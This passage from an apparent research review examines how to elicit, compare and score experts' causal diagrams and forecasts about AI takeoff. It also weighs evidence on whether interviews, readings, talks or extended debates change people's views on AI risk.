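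Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009), in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system?*, found the reverse problem in two textbook diagrams of a growing business. The first had 8 variables and 11 links, and the second had 13 variables and 17 links. The distance ratio between them was only about 0.11. By the closeness method, a rival measure based on shared links regardless of their signs, the diagrams were far apart, because they shared just three links, 27% of those in the first and 18% of those in the second. But both contained the same four loops, with the same signs, which the second described in more detail.

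Schaffernicht and Groesser proposed comparing diagrams at several levels and listing what is shared, missing or changed at each. For Hana and Ivan, the result looks like this:

| | Hana | Ivan | Same in both | Only in Hana's | In both, but changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Links | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Loops | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows that they have no loop in common, which the single ratio did not show. In *A comprehensive method for comparing mental models of dynamic systems* (2011), Schaffernicht and Groesser turned the idea into separate distance ratios for the elements (variables and links), each loop and the whole model. Their program, which they describe in *The SEXTANT software* (2014), calculates these ratios for large samples.

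Differences in detail still make experts' diagrams hard to compare. If one expert draws an arrow from chips to algorithmic improvements and another inserts "experiments" and "tested ideas" between them, a link-by-link comparison shows no agreement. In *Mental models of dynamic systems are different* (2024), Schaffernicht and Groesser suggest choosing variables at a similar level of detail and replacing the chain between each pair with one link that keeps the chain's sign and any delay. They illustrate this with nine participants. The researcher still has to choose the variables, and a careless choice could remove the step on which two experts disagree.

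Experts also use different words for the same thing. Liu, Yang and Jalali (2025), in *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs*, tested nine automatic measures of how similar two diagrams are. Four compare the variables' names and five compare the diagrams' structure. They used a language model to generate 2,000 variations on a diagram of population growth and limited resources. For one variation that had little in common with the original, four of the structural measures gave a similarity of 0, but the fifth gave 0.95 because it is based on the signs on the arrows and not on the variables. The measures that compare names can also overstate similarity. When Liu and colleagues replaced "student enrollment" with "number of ice creams" in a small diagram about schools, one of these measures still gave a similarity of 0.73. For a study with a few dozen takeoff experts, it would be safer for people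 to match the variables by hand, without knowing whose diagram is whose.

### Does the diagram match the belief?

When a researcher draws the diagram from what an expert has said, the simplest check is to have a second person draw one from the same material and compare the two. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Andre and other economists asked people what had caused inflation to rise. Two research assistants each turned the written answers into diagrams. If one assistant recorded a link between two factors, there was a 77% chance that the other did too. They drew exactly the same diagram 51% of the time, a figure that includes answers that only listed direct causes of inflation. When one assistant's diagram contained at least one indirect effect, the other drew the same diagram only 21% of the time.

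Takeoff researchers should worry most about the 21%, because a feedback loop is a chain of indirect effects. Disagreements about single links also compound. If the second coder finds each of the first coder's links 77% of the time, independently of the others, she will find all three links of a software loop only about 46% of the time. Coders of expert interviews may do better, since the interviewer can ask for missing steps and the coders can agree on rules beforehand. But a study that reports agreement only on single links will make its loops seem more reliable than they are.

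Having experts draw the diagram removes the need for a coder, but it may not give a more faithful record. Ambuehl and Huang tested this in a 2025 experiment that the review also describes. Participants spent 100 rounds working with a system of three binary variables. They then answered a full list of questions about how likely each value was, including when someone set one of the other variables by hand. They also drew arrows to show which variables affected which. Their answers predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither their choices nor their answers.

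The listed answers were also about three times closer than random answers to what a mixture of causal diagrams would imply, though the diagrams left much of the variation unexplained. The drawings may have done so badly because participants read arrows differently from researchers. In economists' formal diagrams, an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, while a missing arrow means that it definitely doesn't. Someone unfamiliar with this convention might leave out every link she was unsure of.

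Ambuehl and Huang's experiment does not show that takeoff experts' drawings are worthless. Its participants had just learned an artificial system by trial and error, while takeoff experts have often thought about their subject for years and can explain each arrow. The experiment also did not test what causal loop diagrams are for, because it had no feedback loops and its two-valued variables left little room for a gradual rise or accelerating growth. Experts' drawings still need an independent check, though, because a drawing can look sensible to the expert who made it and to the researcher without predicting anything else that the expert says or does.

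Conditional forecasts could provide that check for takeoff. Hana's diagram has an arrow from chips to algorithmic improvements, so her forecast of software progress should rise if she assumes labs have twice as many chips. If it doesn't, she may think the effect is tiny, or the arrow may not reflect what she believes. An interviewer could limit such questions to the few arrows that close a loop.

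The wording of these questions would have to stay the same throughout. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, Shou and Smithson (2015) gave 73 adults made-up evidence about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. They asked how likely it was that the protein had caused the change, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 samples would change after exposure. The average answer and the amount of disagreement both depended on the question, although the evidence was the same. A takeoff expert might likewise give chips a large role when asked what caused last year's progress and a smaller one when asked what twice as many chips would do next year.

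Some variation in answers is noise. Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered a further experiment in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, again with three two-valued variables and no loops. Their analysis plan includes repeated or overlapping questions to estimate how much answers vary because of noise. Takeoff researchers could do the same with little effort by asking each expert a few questions twice. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether a distance of 0.125 between two of Hana's diagrams reflects a change of mind or noise.

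The gap may also be in the belief itself. People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Ambuehl and colleagues note that people rely on coarse pictures that leave out much of the mechanism, and often don't notice what is missing. An expert may be sure that automated research will speed up AI progress but have no idea how a lab would choose among a million automated experiments. Interviewers should accept "I haven't thought about that" so that they don't push her to invent an answer. Coders should record that reply as a gap in her picture, separately from links she rejects.

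### Scoring forecasts before takeoff is over

Judging whether experts are right about takeoff is harder, because most of it hasn't happened. METR found a rough doubling at Anthropic, which is relevant to the pilot survey's question about a threefold acceleration but doesn't answer it, because that question covers effective compute up to 2029. In the meantime, researchers can score experts' predictions about events with earlier deadlines.

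The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster does best on average by giving her honest opinion. Suppose one person gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance and another gives it 20%. They score 0.85 and 0.64 if it happens, and 0.006 and 0.04 if it doesn't. A single event is weak evidence about who had the better estimate, because both thought it unlikely. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.15 (92% divided by 80%), and if it does, the evidence favours the second by 2.5.

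Many questions are better than one, but they need to be reasonably independent. A boom in AI investment would raise data-centre capacity, company valuations and perhaps benchmark scores together, so a forecaster who got all three right might have made only one good guess.

One of LEAP's forecasts has already proved much too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what the best score by any AI model would be on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 result can't be lower than that. AI reached the score predicted for 2030 about five years early.

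A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and a score of 14% would have meant about two, so the forecast missed by about three problems. Such a small miss would be weak evidence on its own, but in an earlier study the Forecasting Research Institute had found that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The most cautious of Owen's interviewees also looks too pessimistic after METR's report.

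Some forecasters did better than the median. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030. The Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. That would be useful for takeoff if the people who forecast benchmarks more accurately also had a better understanding of what drives progress.

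### What do good forecasts reveal about the causes?

An expert who underestimated the programming score may have overlooked the software loop, or she may have included it and misjudged how soon models would solve this kind of problem. Her error gives her a reason to expect faster progress on similar tests, but she can't tell from it which arrow in her diagram to change.

We also can't safely infer a good diagram from a good forecast. LEAP members who attributed data-centre construction to a bubble will get the same score as those who attributed it to AI agents if their numbers were the same. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a formal version of this problem in economics, where Ellis and Thysen studied how much someone's choices can reveal about the causal diagram behind them. Even under strong assumptions, the choices only narrow it down to a group of diagrams that lead to the same predictions.

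Indicators are more informative when the experts' diagrams differ on them. As AI becomes more capable, Hana expects researchers to have more chips for experiments, while Ivan expects them to have fewer. Records of how many chips a lab's researchers had each quarter would support one of these predictions. It is harder to test whether research done by AI leads to real improvements, because labs have been automating research and buying chips at the same time. A period in which a lab automated much more of its research while its supply of chips stayed the same would provide better evidence than another year in which both grew.

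This kind of test is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If more research by AI led to no extra improvements even when chips were plentiful, Hana would have good reason to doubt her main reinforcing loop. If it did lead to improvements, she would know that the arrow exists and has the right sign, but not whether the loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

The loop may also become stronger or weaker over time. Chan and colleagues assume constant returns to research effort when they calculate a tenfold acceleration, and no benchmark result from 2026 can test whether returns will stay constant once AI has taken over all research tasks from people. An expert who is right about every indicator before that point could still be wrong about what happens afterward.

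## Does drawing out a belief change it?

Drawing a diagram of her beliefs may change an expert's mind, so the diagram can accurately show what she believes at the end of an interview but not what she believed at the start. Psychologists use the word "reactivity" for a change in a belief caused by measuring it, as distinct from persuasion, which is deliberate. In a single interview, reactivity may do little harm, and the expert may even understand takeoff better afterward. It is a bigger problem when researchers interview the same people twice. If an expert's second diagram has a loop that was missing from her first, she may have learned from events in between, or the first interview may have prompted her to think more about the subject.

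No published study appears to have measured reactivity in takeoff experts. The evidence comes from students, laboratory games and workshops for managers.

### How a question can change the answer

Suppose an interviewer asks Jonas, a chip designer, what will happen to the pace of AI research once AI does most of it. He has never thought about this, so he builds an answer on the spot from what he does know. If he forgets the answer by the following week, it was too fleeting to be a mental model in Doyle and Ford's sense. If he remembers it, the interview has given him a new mental model.

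Someone who already has a view may notice a gap in it while drawing it. For example, an expert might draw an arrow from better models to faster research, see that nothing leads back to better models, and add the missing arrow. This can happen to experienced people too, like the process engineer who redrew a curve in one of Ford and Sterman's workshops.

The procedure can also suggest answers. Someone who has just learned to draw causal loop diagrams knows that the interviewer is interested in loops, and may look for them. A facilitator who writes down one idea immediately but questions the next reveals which she prefers, often without meaning to.

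Stating a belief in an interview can make an expert more likely to repeat it later. Someone who has said that a chip shortage won't slow AI research may say so again six months later to avoid looking inconsistent, even if he has begun to doubt it. His answers would then be more stable than his beliefs. A study that finds no change between two interviews therefore can't rule out that the first interview affected the answers in the second.

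*When Questions Change Behavior* (Fitzsimons, 2006) reports three experiments on the "mere-measurement effect", in which people were more likely to do something if they had first answered a question about whether they intended to, provided the action was easy to picture. Intentions differ from beliefs about takeoff because a person can carry out an intention. But if ease of picturing matters for beliefs too, Ford and Sterman's advice to spend several minutes imagining the process could make their procedure more likely to change beliefs than a plain question.

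### Workshops designed to change minds

In *Measuring the Effect of Systems Thinking Interventions on Mental Models*, Doyle, Radzicki and Trees (1996) criticised the way system dynamics researchers studied mental models. Workshops in the field usually begin by drawing out participants' mental models, but their purpose is to improve those models. Once one member of a group starts to share ideas, the others may begin to change theirs. The researchers then have no record of what anyone believed beforehand, so they cannot tell what the workshop achieved.

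Measurement afterwards was often no better. Some researchers used a different procedure at the end, so a difference in results could have come from the change in procedure. Others asked participants whether their thinking had changed, and participants who knew what answer the organisers hoped for could give it. Doyle and colleagues wanted researchers to use exactly the same test before and after.

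They also objected to working in groups. People brainstorming in a group produce fewer and worse ideas than the same number working alone, partly because they interrupt one another and worry about being judged. Some members may privately disagree with the diagram their group agreed on. The facilitator decides when to end each discussion and may stop before people have said everything they know or continue until they start guessing.

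Doyle and colleagues' remaining criticisms apply to a lone expert as well. Small differences in the wording or order of questions can bring different mental models to mind, so they recommended setting a well-defined task close to the decisions people actually make. A new notation may change what people say, and they may go back to their old way of describing things afterwards. Even a real improvement may not last, because the old mental model stays in memory alongside the new one. The old one has had more use and has more connections to other knowledge, so people often use it when they have to decide something.

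Doyle and colleagues based these points mostly on general findings in psychology and did not measure how much each problem distorted actual workshops. In their alternative, participants write an account in their own words, and other people later code it into a diagram. This removes the facilitator's influence, but the facilitator can no longer ask "And what happens then?" when an answer is ambiguous.

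### The long-wave experiment

They tried their method on undergraduates who were learning about the economic long wave, a proposed decades-long cycle of expansion and depression. Half the students took a test beforehand. They looked at data on how US national output had moved above and below its trend since 1800, explained in writing what had caused the pattern, and said how confident they were. A survey form guided their explanations, but they decided how much to include.

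All the students then played a simulation game about the long wave. In the discussion afterwards, they learned an expert explanation, in which managers' decisions lead firms to build up too much capital. Finally, everyone took the test that half of them had already taken. The coders who turned the written accounts into causal loop diagrams did not know which condition each account came from.

Doyle and colleagues list the ten causes that 25 students mentioned most often before and after the game. A dash means the cause was not among the ten.

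| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| War | 80% | 68% |
| Technological advance | 56% | 60% |
| Unemployment rate | 48% | 60% |
| Consumer spending | 40% | – |
| Consumer confidence | 40% | – |
| Government spending | 28% | 36% |
| Stock market crash | 28% | 32% |
| Overproduction of goods | 28% | 48% |
| Wages | 20% | – |
| Natural disaster | 16% | – |
| Management decisions | – | 52% |
| Demand for goods | – | 48% |
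| Excess capital | – | 36% |
| Depreciation | – | 28% |

Before the game, almost all the students explained booms and depressions by separate events such as wars and crashes. Hardly any treated managers' decisions as important or saw a connection between a boom and the depression after it. Afterwards, about half mentioned management decisions, but most still mentioned war (68%, down from 80%, a difference of three students). Doyle and colleagues concluded that students had added the new explanation to their old one instead of replacing it. That conclusion fits the results for war and technology better than those for consumer spending and consumer confidence. Before the game, 40% of students mentioned each of these last two, but neither appeared in the list afterwards, where the lowest entry was 28%.

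The content of over half the students' mental models changed significantly, but there was less evidence that the models became more detailed, better connected or more dynamic. Most students picked up the main points of the expert explanation, but very few understood it in depth. A researcher who counted only new causes would have overestimated how much they had learned. A researcher could make the same mistake with a takeoff expert who mentions compute for the first time in her second interview but still attributes most of the pace of progress to the number of talented researchers.

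The experiment is mainly evidence about teaching, since the students played a game and had a discussion between the tests. One could look for reactivity by comparing the final answers of students who had taken the first test with those of students who hadn't, but Doyle and colleagues' report of their preliminary results does not include this comparison. No group took the test twice without playing the game, so some of the change could also have come from thinking about the same question a second time.

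### Comparing people who were asked with people who weren't

Reactivity is hard to study because researchers can't compare a measured belief with an unmeasured one. Economists get around this by observing something that should depend on the belief, such as how people play a game.

Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs versus Inferred Beliefs*, had pairs of students play the same game 36 times. In each round, both players chose at the same time, and one of them won some money:

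| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses up | Player wins $3.80 | Partner wins 20 cents |
| Player chooses down | Partner wins 20 cents | Player wins 20 cents |

"Up" is attractive because it can win $3.80. If *p* is the chance that the partner plays left, "up" wins $3.80 × *p* on average and "down" wins 20 cents × (1 − *p*), so "up" is better whenever *p* is above 5%. But a partner who expects "up" will play right and win. The player therefore needs to think about what the partner expects, and asking the player to predict the partner's next move might prompt that thought.

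Forty pairs only played the game. In another 46 pairs, each player guessed the other's next move before every round, without any reward. In a further 46, players stated the probability of a move in tenths and earned up to ten cents for accuracy, under a rule based on squared error, as the Brier score is. In an earlier draft, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) describe simulating the experiment beforehand to check that this many pairs would be enough to detect a large effect.

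Asking players to state probabilities for money changed how they played, but asking for simple guesses did not. The change appeared only among players who could win $3.80, and only in the early rounds. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that the large prize attracts people to "up" almost automatically, and that having to state a probability makes them consider the partner's view. The partners could never win more than 20 cents, so they had no strong impulse to overcome. By the later rounds, everyone may have learned from experience to consider the other player's view, including those who hadn't been asked for probabilities.

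Asking players to state probabilities seems to have improved their beliefs. When Rutström and Wilcox fitted a model of learning to the players' choices, it implied more realistic starting beliefs for those who had stated probabilities. A takeoff researcher might welcome a similar effect if she wanted the best possible forecast, but it would mislead her if she wanted to know what experts think when nobody is interviewing them, which is presumably when they make most of their decisions.

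Estimates based on the partner's past moves could predict a player's choices better than the player's own stated probabilities. Rutström and Wilcox point out that people may not be fully aware of the beliefs that guide their actions, in which case they have to estimate those beliefs to report them.

Earlier experiments with other games gave mixed results. In their draft, Rutström and Wilcox list four teams that found that asking about beliefs changed play and three that found no significant effect. They think the results may differ because asking affects play only when impulse and careful thought lead to different choices, though some of the studies may have been too small to detect an effect.

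In an Amsterdam experiment reported in *Does reporting beliefs change beliefs?* (Sonnemans, 2024), participants answered trivia questions and then estimated how many they had got right. The payment rule penalised overestimates more heavily for some participants and underestimates more heavily for others, which led the two groups to report different numbers. If people come to believe what they report, this difference should have carried over into later answers. But the groups differed only marginally when they then rated how likely each of their answers was to be right, and they did not differ in whether they chose to be paid per correct answer or to compete in a tournament, a choice that should depend on confidence.

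This result suggests that committing to a number does little to change the underlying belief, at least within one session. The experiment can't show whether being asked at all had an effect, because everyone in it reported an estimate. Participants also had little reason to defend their estimates, whereas takeoff experts may have published theirs and so have more reason to defend them.

### A changed report or a changed belief?

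In Sonnemans' experiment, payment moved what people reported and left their beliefs almost unchanged. The format of a question can do the same. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, studied how reports depend on the number of options. Someone with no idea of the answer might spread her probability evenly, giving 50% to each of two options or 25% to each of four. Zihlmann calls this the cognitive default. It contains no information about the question, but it affected the average answer in all four of his settings:

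| What participants judged | Lower default | Higher default |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular urn had been selected | 46% | 50% |
| Chance of ranking first in a group of four | 22% | 38% |
| Chance that a sports team would win | 38% | 46% |
| Chance that inflation would be between −2% and 2% | 6% | 9% |

In the second setting, one group gave probabilities for ranking first and for not ranking first, and the other gave a probability for each of the four ranks. Compared with the true average chance of ranking first, which is 25%, the first group looked very overconfident and the second did not. Both groups had the same incentive to answer accurately.

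Zihlmann explains this with a simple model in which a report mixes the person's belief with the default:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The weight on the default, α, ranges from 0 for someone who reports her belief exactly to 1 for someone who repeats the default. Zihlmann randomly assigned people to the two formats, so the two groups' average beliefs should have been the same, and the gap between their average reports gives an estimate of α. For the ranking question, the reports differ by 16 points and the defaults by 25, so α is 16 ÷ 25, or 0.64. The average belief is then (38 − 0.64 × 50) ÷ 0.36, or about 17%. According to the model, people who had looked overconfident in one format and realistic in the other were underconfident.

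Takeoff experts may rely on the default much less, but even a small weight would matter. Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast, and her weight on the default, α, is 0.2. If the interviewer asks whether this will happen or not, she reports 18%. If the interviewer asks her to divide 100% among four ranges of speed, including "more than three times", she reports 13%. A researcher who used the first format in spring and the second in autumn would see her forecast fall by five percentage points, even though her belief had not changed.

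Other parts of the procedure can also change the answers people give. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that telling people more about how a payment rule works made them report less truthfully, shifting their answers towards the centre. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) also found that answers shifted towards the middle of the available range, and ruled out that this was because participants had misunderstood the underlying distribution.

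Zihlmann's model assumes that the belief exists before the question and that the question's format doesn't change it. The beliefs he estimated by correcting participants' reports predicted both outcomes and participants' own behaviour better than the raw reports did, which supports the model. But the gap between two groups' answers doesn't by itself show whether the format changed only their reports or also their beliefs, since someone who has just written down 38% might start to believe it.

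A follow-up question can help show whether a question's format changed experts' beliefs or only their reports. A takeoff researcher could randomly give half the experts a question with two answer options and the other half the same question with four, then ask everyone the same related question, such as how they would divide a budget between preparing for fast and slow takeoff. If the groups answer the first question differently but the follow-up alike, the format probably changed only their reports. If their follow-up answers also differ, it may have changed their beliefs.

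### What building a diagram does to people

Drawing a causal diagram requires more thought than stating a probability, and system dynamics is based on the idea that drawing one improves how people think. *How Do We Measure and Increase Systems Thinking?* (Frantz, Blotner and Petersen, 2025) tested this by having participants build causal loop models of ecological or economic systems. Afterwards, participants rated themselves higher on systems thinking but did no better on tests of reasoning about a system. An expert may therefore feel that drawing a diagram clarified her thinking even if she reasons no better than before.

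*How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies of learning from models, cites an earlier warning about the opposite error, that workshop participants often don't notice that their mental models have changed. So researchers can't find out whether an interview changed an expert's beliefs just by asking the expert at the end.

O'Neill and colleagues found that researchers seldom test directly whether working with a model improves people's mental models and thereby their decisions. People built models in 16 of the studies and used ready-made ones in 19, but only three studies included both, so there is little evidence on what building a model adds over using one. Even after teaching, learners' mental models stayed far less accurate than experts', and the gains could be fragile.

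These studies mostly measure whether people got better at something, but reactivity requires only that they changed. For example, drawing the software loop in the middle of the page could make an expert more worried about it without making her any better at reasoning about feedback.

The best evidence that drawing sessions can change experienced people's views comes from group model building, in which a group draws a causal diagram with a facilitator. Scott's *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building* describes workshops for 52 middle managers and subject experts planning how to carry out their organisation's new strategy. They worked in four groups for a total of five hours, drawing behaviour-over-time graphs and causal loop diagrams. They stated which actions they preferred before and after the workshops.

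Only 15% of the responses after the workshops were unchanged, while 47% had come from other participants and 38% were new ideas that arose from the modelling. A year later the changes had lasted, and participants' views were still more alike than before the workshops. The organisation had since changed and never acted on the recommendations, so nobody had reminded participants of them. O'Neill and colleagues note that agreement in a workshop may just be conformity, but people who had only been going along with their colleagues would have had little reason to give the same answers a year later.

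The workshops had no control group, so five hours of ordinary discussion might have changed as many views. Scott also measured which actions participants preferred, and inferred from the persistence of those preferences that their mental models had changed. But a manager may prefer a different action because a colleague has told her what it costs, without changing her beliefs about cause and effect.

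For an expert who draws alone, the 38% is more relevant than the 47%, because she has no other participants to learn from. Even 38% is probably too high, since the new ideas arose in a group with a facilitator. In interviews a year later, 30 participants gave their own explanations of what had changed their thinking. Scott counted 36 remarks that fitted the idea of the diagram as a "boundary object", a shared picture that everyone can see and alter and that helps people trust one another and agree. Each of the three rival explanations had between four and eight supporting remarks. As Scott acknowledges, people have limited insight into how they learn, and ten of the 30 had since attended other workshops with the same facilitator. But if the participants were right, much of the effect came from drawing as a group, and a private interview should change an expert's thinking less. One participant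 thought even the workshop was "not so much about changing your mind as just clarifying what you think".

### Would takeoff experts change their minds?

Students who have never thought about the long wave have little to give up when they adopt a new explanation. Experts who have argued about takeoff for years have already heard most of the objections to their views, and an interviewer's neutral question is unlikely to change their minds. If old mental models persist because people have used them more, as Doyle and colleagues argue, an expert's should be especially hard to replace. The players in Rutström and Wilcox's game also stopped reacting to the questions as they gained experience.

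Players gained that experience over 36 rounds, seeing the result each time. Takeoff experts have debated for years but have had very little feedback on whether they are right, so they may have rehearsed their views thoroughly without testing them much. Scott's participants were chosen partly for their knowledge of the subject, and most of their answers still changed.

Experts have also thought about some parts of the subject more than others. Someone who has written several papers on whether scarce compute will limit automated research will probably draw the same arrows for it however often an interviewer asks. But she may never have considered how short the software loop could become, and would have to work out that part of her answer during the interview. Asking is therefore likely to change some arrows in her diagram more than others. The interviewer could ask which links she had thought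 about before, but people tend to assume they have always held their current view, so her answers would be only a rough guide.

A direct test would randomly divide experts into two groups. One group would draw a diagram and then forecast the chance of a threefold acceleration, and the other would only make the forecast. A difference between the groups' average forecasts would show that drawing had changed either the experts' beliefs or how they reported them.

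The difficulty is finding enough experts. Suppose individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A study with 25 people, as in Field and colleagues' interviews, would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it were larger than about 20 points. A study with 277, the number of experts in LEAP's second round, could detect an effect of about 7 points, but would require nearly 140 drawing sessions. Asking each expert for a forecast before and after drawing would require fewer people, but the first forecast could influence the second, and separating that influence from the effect of drawing would require additional groups.

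## Do arguments, teaching or model building change views about AI?

Studies of deliberate persuasion give a rough idea of how much an interview could change an expert's views. If experts hardly change their forecasts after weeks of argument, an hour of neutral questions probably won't change them much either, at least on points the experts have already thought about.

Most of these studies asked about the risk of catastrophe, not about takeoff, and one belief can change without the other changing. For example, someone may become more worried about extinction because she has lost confidence in AI companies' safety work, without expecting AI to improve any faster. The clearest records of changed beliefs about takeoff come from forecasters who built and revised their own models of it.

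### Five minutes of reading

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether short texts could change experts' minds. He emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 took part, most of them academics. They rated nine statements, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", on a five-point scale. Each then spent a few minutes reading one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again.

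Three of the texts were warnings: one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that takeoff will be fast. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED news story that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but no change was statistically significant, and those who read Aschenbrenner responded much like those who read the WIRED story.

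Field thinks this may show that experts hold firm worldviews and find it hard to update them. The experiment was too small to tell. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and ratings of the statements had standard deviations of 1.03 to 1.32 points. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1.2 and that people's first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the change is then 1.2 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.76. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about

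2.8 × 0.76 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.64 points.

For the experiment to reliably detect a difference between two texts, almost two in three readers of one would have had to move a full step further than the readers of the other. Pooling the three warnings and comparing them with the WIRED story lowers the required average difference only to about half a point. Academics averaged 3.27 on the statement that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and safety researchers averaged 1.57. The experiment might well have missed the effect of an essay that moved its readers more than a third of the way from the academics' average to the safety researchers' average.

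A larger sample would still have revealed little about takeoff, because none of the nine statements was about its speed. The closest were that AGI is too far away to worry about and that existing methods can produce it. If Aschenbrenner had persuaded a reader that automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence, no statement let them record this view. The optional comments were more informative. One participant objected that extrapolating a trend assumes it won't plateau, a causal objection that an interviewer could have followed up.

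Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI safety fellowship.

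In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey took place only once, so it can't separate the effect of the class from whatever led students to take it.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave to the same anonymous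 survey before and after the event.

The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
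| Mean confidence in that answer, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The medians make the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one. The median moved a whole range because enough people near the middle crossed a boundary, but the mean rose by only about six points.

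People who said they had heard less about the subject changed their views more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

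This pattern fits the idea that experts have already heard most of the arguments, but the bottom row is weak evidence for it. Even if self-described experts moved up as often as people who had heard "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of ten would do so (0.78 to the tenth power). Respondents also reported their earlier exposure only after the event. People who felt they had learned a lot from the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand, which alone would create part of the pattern.

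The groups had started with similar estimates, so by the end the people who knew the subject least tended to give the highest ones. They may have caught up on good arguments that the others had learned years before, but then the others would probably have started higher. Or they may have reacted strongly to an unfamiliar case and would have lowered their estimates after hearing more replies to it. A survey some months later might have helped distinguish these explanations, but Kestin and Soares report only that evening's answers.

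Chance is unlikely to produce 29 increases and six decreases. But there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice or wanting to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend. In 2023, the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question was 5%, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Soares had a stake in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and helped write up the survey. Anonymous answers and Kestin's counterarguments reduce these problems but don't remove them.

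An evening talk may be more persuasive than a short text. Even if it isn't, the two results are compatible, because Field's experiment would probably have missed a difference between texts as small as the 0.3-point rise in confidence at Harvard. Neither Field nor Kestin and Soares asked about the pace of AI progress, so the studies don't show whether anyone's expectations about it changed.

### Eight weeks of argument

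The strongest test of argument among well-informed people is a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an earlier tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction, and one suggested explanation was lack of time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

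| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

After eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's forecast had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. People often quote only the later figures when describing the gap. The concerned group accounted for nearly all the movement in percentage points, but the two groups' odds changed by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, from 1:999 to about 1:832. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end.

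Even this small movement may not have come from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. A comparison group that made the same forecasts without the discussions would have shown how much of the change was due to the news.

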